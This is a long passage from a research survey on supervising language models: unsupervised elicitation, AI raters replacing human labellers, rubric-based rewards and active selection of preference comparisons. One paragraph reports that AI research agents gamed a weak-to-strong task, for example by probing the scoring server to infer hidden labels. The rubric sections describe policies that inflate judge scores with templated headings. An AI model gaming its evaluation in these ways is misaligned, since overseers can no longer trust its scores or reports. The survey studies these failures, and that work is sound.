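In early 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods do nearly as well on these datasets. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones, apparently because the examples make the task clear. They closed 91 to 99% of the gap to training on correct labels by having the model label examples repeatedly, using its previous answers as examples and removing contradictions, and then training on the results. Matching the performance of training on correct labels in these tests is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

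The results also depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved results by around 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly did not improve. They think the model learns something new from a larger set of correct labels, which it can't do from labels it produced itself. They did not test ICM itself on the larger set.

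They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the chatbot comparisons, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before it had labelled 256 examples, although ICM's creators confirmed the settings. For the misconceptions dataset, the contradiction check had used the correct answers to decide which responses must share a label. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The check required these to be all true or all false, and they can't all be true. The 90.9% in the table may therefore be too high.

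Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on less convenient data. They included a method related to ICM that needs less compute, though not ICM itself, along with probes trained without labels or only on easy examples. When they added a remark that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods also gave political opinions, which have no correct answer, about as much confidence as solutions to mathematics problems.

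In another test, which involved rare failures, the methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only one method exceeded 0.75, a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on easy labels can therefore work even on a very different task, though not reliably.

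Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or any method that retrains the whole model, so some of these may do better. Their results are still a serious warning, because developers would use unsupervised methods mainly where they have no correct labels. In the political test, the researchers could tell that the methods had learned the wrong concept only because the correct labels were available.

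### AI agents that search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems improve weak-to-strong training. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each received a different vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their task was to train a student with 4 billion parameters, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion, to predict which chat responses people preferred. Whenever an agent submitted predictions, a server that held the correct labels returned the PGR.

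Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people were adjusting known ones. Even so, 0.97 is far above the roughly one tenth of the gap that Burns and colleagues had usually recovered on this kind of task.

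Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the study. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted how the strong model already grouped similar texts. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, used the strong model's preferences to estimate which of the supervisor's labels were wrong. It trained the student on corrected labels, then used the student to correct the labels again.

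The agents' best method also worked on two tasks they had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its products, and found a gain of half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was the one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the large model's own preferences too crudely. They tried only one method at this scale, so the result does not rule out the others, but it gives no reason to expect a PGR near 0.97 in a commercial model.

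The agents also tried to game the task. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without using the supervisor. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others changed a single prediction, submitted the set again and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

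Anthropic chose this problem because a single number measures success. The server needed the correct labels to calculate it, and nobody has such labels for a task that people cannot judge.

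## AI raters in place of most human raters

Burns and colleagues used a small model as the supervisor to study the effect of unreliable labels. Developers more often use a capable model to label outputs because it takes less time and money than hiring people. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a model's labels but otherwise follows the same steps as RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers one output with the probability that an AI rater does. The result then depends on how closely these probabilities match and how training affects the difference.

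### How a language model labels a comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google had a general-purpose model, PaLM 2 Large, label pairs of summaries from the Reddit dataset. The procedure has four steps:

1. The prompt explains what makes a good summary, then gives the post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2.
2. The model writes an explanation of which summary is better.
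3. The researchers add "Preferred Summary=" to the end of the text and read off the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next token.
4. They repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results.

The two probabilities may not add up to 1, because the model could also continue in some other way. The researchers therefore rescale them:

P(summary 1 is better) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

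If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, the first summary's normalized score is 0.8. With the order reversed, the same summary might score only 0.4, for an average of 0.6. The researchers train the reward model on the 0.6 itself, so it learns that the first summary is probably only slightly better.

Swapping the order of the responses matters because models often favour one position. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging across the two orders cancels this preference but doesn't show which response is better, so many of these pairs get a label near 0.5, which is of little use for training the reward model.

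The wording of the prompt made a modest difference. With a one-sentence instruction, PaLM 2 Large agreed with human labellers on 76.1% of pairs. Detailed instructions and a written explanation from the model raised this to 78.0%, while detailed instructions with eight worked examples lowered it to 69.8%. The model's explanations are not always reliable. In one post, the author worries that his girlfriend will meet someone else when she starts college. The model rejected a summary for claiming that she had graduated, but the summary mentions her "lack of college graduation".

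### What people still supply

Lee and colleagues' prompt includes a human-written definition of a good summary, which covers the same four qualities that Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated. Using written principles to produce labels goes back to Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in 2022. In that method, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to revise its own answers and to choose between pairs of answers. Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences, and Lee and colleagues point out that that study did not directly compare the two.

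Some developers also give the AI rater examples. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI raters followed nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators and received up to eight example comparisons retrieved from a trusted set.

People also have to check the results. Lee and colleagues had three people judge each of about 2,000 sets of responses from the trained policies. They recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a bias the AI rater passes on could do serious harm.

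### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee and colleagues trained one policy with AI labels and another with the original human labels. Human evaluators then compared the two policies with each other and with the model they were trained from. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy named in each row.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful chat responses |
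|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human feedback in the first two columns of results are too small to matter much. In a separate test on harmful chat requests, evaluators rated as harmless 88% of responses from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the starting model.

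In one post, a teenager buys a used computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000, and his mother orders him to return the computer. The summary from the AI-feedback policy gives the computer's price as 7,000 kroner but mentions that he paid partly with a shared family card. The human-feedback summary has the right prices but omits the card.

Lee and colleagues measured the rater's 78% agreement with people only on pairs where the original labeller had been confident. People would probably have agreed with each other more often on such pairs, as GPT-4 did with the labellers in Hu and colleagues' study. The 78% may therefore overstate how well the rater compares with people, who agreed with each other 73 to 77% of the time in Stiennon and colleagues' study.

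Matching human labels more closely doesn't guarantee a better policy. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, but the policies trained with them were equally good. Using AI labels from the one-sentence prompt raised the reward model's accuracy to 77.9%, but people preferred the original AI-feedback policy's summaries to the new policy's 59% of the time.

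Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at 2023 prices, including showing the two responses in both orders, while a human label cost $0.67. The human figure covers only reading about 304 words, not recruiting or training labellers. According to *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), an AI judgement now costs $0.01 or less.

A developer with ordinary labellers and short texts could therefore replace most human labels with AI labels at little loss. The experiment is much weaker evidence about outputs that are hard to evaluate, since almost anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post. Adding AI labels to the human ones did not improve the policy, so simply pooling the two isn't enough to combine their strengths.

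### Dividing the work by confidence

A better way to combine AI and human raters is to give people the items the AI rater is likely to get wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the language model Gemini. Raters judged whether each sentence was factually accurate, and more careful human raters had already supplied the correct labels.

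The AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. After discarding attempts in the wrong format, the researchers took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence. They then applied a simple rule:

- if confidence is above 0.62, accept the AI rater's verdict;
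- otherwise, use the majority verdict of several people.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people on uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with people who saw its evidence on uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low (71.3% correct against 60.5%). Having people rate only these sentences, about 15% of the total, raises overall accuracy by about 1.6 points over the AI rater alone and cuts the human work by about 85%. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

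The method needs an AI rater whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, and it does not correct mistakes the rater makes confidently. Based on the published figures, the AI rater made an estimated 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences that the rule never sent to people. Those 125 make up roughly three quarters of the mistakes that remain under the best arrangement in the table.

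*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) uses a controlled amount of human review to label e-commerce products. For each item, the system estimates whether a model's direct answer is good enough, whether longer reasoning would help, or whether both are likely to be unreliable. People handle the items in the last group, and developers can track how accuracy changes with the amount of review. The study treats the human verdict as correct, although it acknowledges that people disagree about subjective rules.

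The same idea works between a reward model and a more expensive AI judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), sending the judge the comparisons the reward model was uncertain about gave better results than sending it the same number at random. The paper suggests sending the most uncertain comparisons to people but does not test this.

### Help that makes people rely on the AI too much

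Jain and colleagues also varied what people saw of the AI rater's work on the uncertain sentences. They compared raters who had help with raters who worked alone, separately for sentences the AI rater got right and sentences it got wrong.

| What people saw | When the AI rater was right | When the AI rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (71.3% → 79.3%) | No clear change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
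| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest explanation was the most helpful when the AI rater was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned people that it could mislead them. Quotations without a conclusion were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on the uncertain sentences. They gave people something to check and left the judgement to them. People may have ignored the two opposing cases, which contained twice as much text as any other kind of help.

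In a later round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI rater's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. People working alone were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, apparently because they had practised. The experiment that reached 91.3% was also open to people who had taken part before, so some of its two-point gain over unassisted people may come from practice. Unassisted people and the AI rater together reached 90.3% in the later round.

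### Rubrics that an expert writes once

A doctor who compares two answers to a medical question produces one label. If the doctor instead writes a rubric for the question, an AI rater could apply it to every answer the policy writes during training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) takes this approach to tasks with no single correct answer. A rubric also makes explicit which qualities are rewarded, which is not visible in a reward model trained on preferences.

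The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = Σ (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not) / Σ weights

For a question about a baby's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for saying when to seek urgent care, 3 for the correct dose of medicine and 2 for clear language. An answer that gets only the dose wrong would score 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

*Chasing the Tail*, a 2025 paper from the data company Scale AI, argues that overoptimisation comes mainly from rewards that do not distinguish excellent responses from very good ones. It reports that rubrics written to make this distinction substantially reduce overoptimisation. Later work, some of it also from Scale, found that rubrics do not eliminate it.

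### Scores that rise while quality falls

In September 2026, Scale Labs described policies whose scores from the training judge keep rising while the true quality of their answers declines. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the experiments in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini to apply the rubrics. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. This gold judge cost about 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to use for every reward.

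On the medical questions, the largest policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The training judge's errors nearly all favoured the policy. It often accepted criteria that the gold judge rejected, but rejected at most 3.1% that the gold judge accepted.

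Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Many rubrics contained generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy could get part of the reward on almost any question by using the same template. The training rubrics came from an automatically assembled collection. Rubrics that experts write for individual questions might be harder to exploit, but Yang and colleagues did not train on any.

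Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The training algorithm compares 16 answers to the same question, so all 16 must be scored on the same criteria. Evaluation still uses the whole rubric.

Leaving out criteria at random might help by giving the policy a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the first leads by either 4 or 0, while the second usually leads by between 1 and 3. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as an intuition.

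| Criteria left out | Medical, best gold score | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best gold score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. On the science questions, the score of the policy trained with half the criteria left out still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. Peak scores hardly differ with and without dropout, so a developer who can regularly check the policy with a gold judge would gain more by stopping training at the peak. Dropout is mainly useful to developers who can't tell where the peak is. On the medical questions, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than leaving out none. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

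Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken the effect of randomly leaving criteria out. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and leaving them out together raised the gold score further. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) concentrate the reward on the criteria that best separate the policy's answers. That method did worse on the medical questions than leaving the rubric unchanged.

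*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows why a better judge is not enough. Stronger training judges greatly reduced the exploitation, but training still made answers more complete while making them less correct, concise and relevant. Judges grading without a rubric also rated the answers worse overall. Listing everything an answer should not contain is much harder than writing a criterion for something it should contain.

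### Errors that the rater and the policy share

Like a critic, an AI rater may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. If a policy and its rater both treat a false medical claim as true, training will reinforce the claim. The rater will also have high confidence in its rating, so Jain and colleagues' rule would never send the claim to a person.

Training can improve a model even when the rater is the same model. Lee and colleagues had a small PaLM 2 model score chat responses directly, from 1 to 10, to train a policy that started as an identical copy. People preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's 66% of the time. The model could evidently recognise better responses than it usually wrote. But an average preference for more helpful responses doesn't show how many false beliefs remained after training.

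A second AI rater offers less protection than it seems to. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or prompts can be near-copies, so one judge's verdict adds almost nothing once the others' are known. Yang and colleagues' gold judge came from a different company, and a constant bias in it could not have produced a falling score. But the study would have missed any mistake that both judges accepted, so the real decline could have been larger than measured.

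People also make mistakes, but in the fact-checking study their mistakes differed from the AI rater's often enough for their checks to be useful. They can also find errors among the AI rater's confident verdicts if developers give them a random sample of those as well as the doubtful ones. About 7.6% of the confident verdicts in that study were wrong. In specialised fields the checkers would have to be experts, since RAND, a research organisation, describes AI judges as particularly prone to diverge from expert judgement on scientific and safety-critical questions.

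## Choosing which comparisons to put to people

Experts have little time, so developers want each expert judgement to improve the model as much as possible. One approach is active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the items that people label. In RLHF, the algorithm usually chooses which two outputs a labeller will compare.

### Why most comparisons teach little

A reward model learns little from a label it could already predict. Suppose the model gives a 95% chance that a labeller will prefer summary A to summary B, and a 50% chance of preferring C to D. The strength of each training step is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. If the 95% is accurate, the strength for the first pair is usually 0.05 and occasionally 0.95, which averages 0.095. For the second pair it is always 0.5, about five times that average. A label on the first pair conveys about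 0.29 bits of information on average, and a label on the second conveys 1 bit.

A 50% prediction can have two causes, however. The reward model may have learned too little to tell the summaries apart, or people may really disagree, like the 22 labellers who split equally over the road-trip summaries. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses the standard terms, calling the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the labels themselves.

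A single reward model gives 50% in both cases. To separate them, developers can train an ensemble of reward models that start from different random values. Suppose five of them make these predictions (invented figures):

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first summary wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% | 50% | 0.10 |
| E and F | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |

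A label on C and D gives evidence about which models are wrong. All five models predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer E to F, so a label on that pair would change little.

### Four ways to collect comparisons

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how much this kind of selection could save. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family that had learned from demonstrations but not yet from comparisons. Training used 200,000 prompts on many subjects, including writing, coding and mathematics, with one comparison per prompt.

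Asghari and colleagues made these comparisons with a simulator instead of people. The simulator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, converted the difference into a probability with the usual sigmoid formula, and picked a winner at random with that probability.

They compared four training schemes, which collected choices in batches of 64:

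- **Offline RLHF.** The starting policy writes all the responses. The reward model trains on all the choices, and the policy then trains against the finished reward model.
- **Periodic RLHF.** After every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, the researchers retrain both models from their starting points on all the data so far. The new policy writes the next responses.
- **Online RLHF.** Both models change a little after every batch. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them chosen at random.
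- **Information-directed exploration.** This works like online RLHF, except that an ensemble chooses the two responses.

The ensemble consists of 100 small networks that share the main body of the reward model and add less than 5% to its size. Each network's score includes a random component that never changes and one that learns from the labels. The networks therefore disagree at first, and their scores converge where the labels provide evidence. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. Every network predicts the winner of each pair, and the algorithm sends the simulator the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

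In one example, the task is to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", where choosing between them shows which answer is better.

### How the policy learns from each comparison

The two online schemes change the policy by this rule:

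change = (p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(Y) − β · ∇ KL(anchor ‖ policy)

Here π(Y) is the probability that the policy writes response Y, and ∇ log π(Y) is the change in the policy's parameters that raises this probability fastest. The factor p is the reward model's predicted chance that Y would beat the other response. The first term generally makes Y more likely if p is above one half, and it makes Y less likely if p is well below one half. The algorithm applies the rule to each pair in both orders. If p is 0.8 for the better response, then without ε that response's factor is 0.3 and the other's is −0.3.

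The second term is a KL penalty of strength β, whose anchor is a running average of the policy's recent parameters. The penalty therefore slows sudden changes but does not tie the policy to its starting point, as the penalty used for Reddit summaries does.

The remaining term, ε, is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge". If ε were 0.05 (an invented value), the two factors in the example would become 0.35 and −0.25. Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or learning more slowly limited the damage, but gave lower win rates than the nudge. The nudge may help because making a response less likely does not determine what the policy will write instead. With the nudge, the updates on balance favour responses that the policy already writes.

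The policy also learns from comparisons that the simulator never made. For each batch of 64 labelled prompts, the algorithm has the policy write 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. It scores these responses using only the reward model's predictions, then updates the policy on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses. A more accurate reward model therefore improves many updates besides those on the labelled pairs.

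### A tenfold saving with simulated choices

Asghari and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

Only part of this saving comes from choosing the pairs. Online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, whose reward model never trains on the kind of responses the policy learns to write. Offline RLHF is a weak baseline, since Stiennon and colleagues were already collecting new comparisons from improved policies in 2020.

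The abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rates of both schemes:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each scheme. The curves predict that a million labels with information-directed exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline prediction goes 5,000 times beyond the data. The predicted gain is also very sensitive to b. The two reported gains imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

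Even the tenfold saving is uncertain for human labels, because it was measured with a simulator. The simulator's choices follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes, and they come from a single set of preferences, whereas real labellers differ from one another and get tired. The simulator also judged the final win rates, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have appeared to improve. Asghari and colleagues argue that because the simulator is much larger than the policy, its preferences may be complex enough to resemble people's. This is a reasonable response to the concern that the simulated preferences were too simple, but it doesn't address the other problems.

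Tests with real labels suggest that these differences matter. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studied control tasks, such as moving through a maze, rather than text. With crowd-sourced human preferences, no method did better with selected comparisons than with random ones, and none predicted the preferences well. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), methods designed for unreliable annotators classified news articles better than methods that selected items only for how informative they were.

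### Close calls or clear differences

The most uncertain comparison is not always the best one to train on. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models from 12 families respond to each prompt, then tested rules for choosing two of the responses. An ensemble predicted the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that prediction. A large language model, in place of a person, scored the two chosen responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instructions.

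They used the finished comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter policy and an ordinary reward model. They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the compared responses without a separate reward model. The table shows how much each improved over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
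|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted difference in quality (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Responses from a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB are new methods that pair a good response with a much worse one. DRTS draws a plausible score at random for each response and picks the responses with the highest and lowest scores. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose scores could plausibly differ the most, given the uncertainty. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen in these ways did better than one trained on 60,000 random comparisons. This is the basis for the claim that the methods can match or beat random selection with as little as one sixth of the data. The reduction was smaller for reward models,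 which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

DPO can produce this result even if predictable labels add little information, because the two responses are themselves training material. The policy learns to write more like the winner and less like the loser, so a clear difference gives it a clearer example. The most uncertain comparison often pairs two similar responses, which give the policy little to imitate or avoid.

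The last row of the table supports this explanation. Here nobody judged the responses, and the training data always labelled the 32-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. This produced the best policy, although it worked much less well with two other training algorithms and produced by far the worst reward model. Much of the benefit for the policy therefore came from the contrast between the responses rather than from the judge's verdict. This is useful for ordinary chat, but on a hard task a developer may not have two models where one is so certain to be better.

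Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little or no gain from selection in a similar kind of training. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters, using labels from other models. The algorithm chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in quality. Random pairs gave about the same win rates or better, and selection made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. The result probably differs partly because the responses all came from a single policy, so they varied less in quality than responses from 30 models.

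Selection did make training more stable for the weakest policy, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In harmlessness training with two of the judges, random pairs lowered the model's average benchmark accuracy by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with the other, and results varied greatly between runs. Selected pairs left its accuracy almost unchanged. The extra computing time would also matter less if each comparison took an expert an hour. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method on two datasets.

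### How many labels a close call needs

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) calculates how many labels an algorithm needs to predict the preferred response in every pair of a collection. It assumes a single true set of preferences, with labels that vary randomly around it. The pairs closest in quality then need the most labels, because halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it.

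Suppose there are d pairs, and a label on one pair reveals nothing about the others. The true difference in score is 1 for all but one of them, and a small number ε for the last. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels needed are:

reducing uncertainty equally on every pair: d/ε²

asking only about pairs that are still undecided: d + 1/ε²

With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200. The first method keeps collecting judgments on 99 pairs that it could have settled much earlier.

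Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm finds undecided pairs by subtracting the size of each pair's estimated difference from that estimate's margin of error. A pair with an estimated difference of 2.0 and a margin of 1.5 gets −0.5, so its winner is already clear. A pair with an estimated difference of 0.1 and a margin of 0.6 gets 0.5, so the algorithm asks about this pair, although its estimate is more precise.

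They tested this algorithm on existing human comparisons of chatbot responses. A model trained on the comparisons it chose predicted labels more accurately than models trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other methods. They trained only a single layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model, so the test does not show how much a full reward model would benefit.

Predicting every winner may also be the wrong goal, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm. Zhao and Jun leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the policy trained on it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) instead analyses how quickly the policy itself improves. Li and Yan prove that one existing method, which favours responses of uncertain quality, can waste a very large number of comparisons.

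In Li and Yan's example, there are three possible responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. If the method starts with the two poor responses, it remains uncertain how each compares with the good one. It therefore keeps comparing the poor responses with each other, which never resolves the uncertainty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of strength 0.05, their formula gives at least a 16% chance that this continues for more than 240 million comparisons. Comparing every response with one from a fixed, poor policy can also fail, because the outcome is nearly always the same. Li and Yan propose comparing responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one.

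### Selection on tasks that are hard to judge

Choosing comparisons well lowers the number of judgements a developer needs but does not make each judgement more accurate. If hurried labellers tend to prefer a convincing wrong answer, the reward model will learn that preference from fewer labels. The labels may also get worse, because people disagree more about close comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor got their least accurate reward model from comparisons of this kind.

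If all the networks in an ensemble share an error, as pooled reward models can, their predictions will vary little on the comparisons it affects, and an algorithm that selects for high variance will tend to pass over them. Adding some random comparisons would give people a chance to find the error.

Developers can also choose whom to ask, just as they can send an AI rater's doubtful verdicts to people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that estimate a reliability β for each labeller:

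P(labeller prefers the first response) = σ( β · (r₁ − r₂) )

If two responses' true scores differ by 1, a labeller with β = 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a labeller with β = 0.2 only 55% of the time. Sending difficult comparisons to more reliable labellers, when they are available, makes the labels more accurate on average.

How much time we save by selecting comparisons depends on which part of the labeller's work is slow. Once a labeller has spent 12 hours reading a novel, comparing another two summaries of it takes only minutes. Choosing which novels people read could therefore save far more time than choosing which pairs of summaries they compare for each novel. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm chooses only the responses, and they leave the choice of prompts to future work.

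In principle, selection should matter most when labels are very scarce. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that random comparisons are often redundant with so few labels, and that adaptive selection gives significant gains. But an ensemble also needs labels before its uncertainty estimates are useful, and selection did not help in a 2026 experiment with expert feedback.

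Asghari and colleagues expect some comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex. For these, they suggest having people check an AI system's reasons for preferring one response, and their algorithm could choose which reasons people check.

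## Expert reviews of stories and research plans

A comparison shows which of two outputs an expert prefers, but not why. An expert who has just read a short story closely could also write down what is wrong with it without rereading it. Ye and Benton used two tasks with no right answer to test whether such reviews let developers train a model with far fewer expert judgements.

### Two tasks and a stand-in for the expert

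For the stories, the policy was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote about 1,000 words on a topic of one to five words. For the plans, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a real proposal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and described the best first experiment in about 1,000 words. Someone had to be able to carry out the plan in about a week without making further design decisions.

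A stronger model wrote the expert reviews, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the research plans, and no human expert took part. The model wrote a detailed review of each output and then scored it from 0 to 100. For plans, a score of 50 meant the quality expected of a median alignment researcher. Its scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points.

Ye and Benton used a model as the expert so that they could measure the best attainable result, which would have required far too many reviews if people had done them. They trained each policy directly on the expert's scores for about 100,000 outputs, which raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a share of that improvement. PGR is approximate here because longer training made the outputs collapse onto a few patterns, and Ye and Benton decided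 by hand where to stop.

### Correcting the grader during training

In the more economical methods, a weaker AI rater, the grader, scores the outputs during training. The grader starts as the same model as the policy. Ye and Benton either changed the grader's prompt or fine-tuned it, which means training it further. With rubrics in the prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The policy writes new outputs, and the expert reviews and scores some of them.
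2. The expert model reads ten outputs with its own reviews and the grader's attempts, then writes a rubric to bring the grader's scores closer to its own. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the researchers keep the three rubrics that work best on outputs the expert has already scored.
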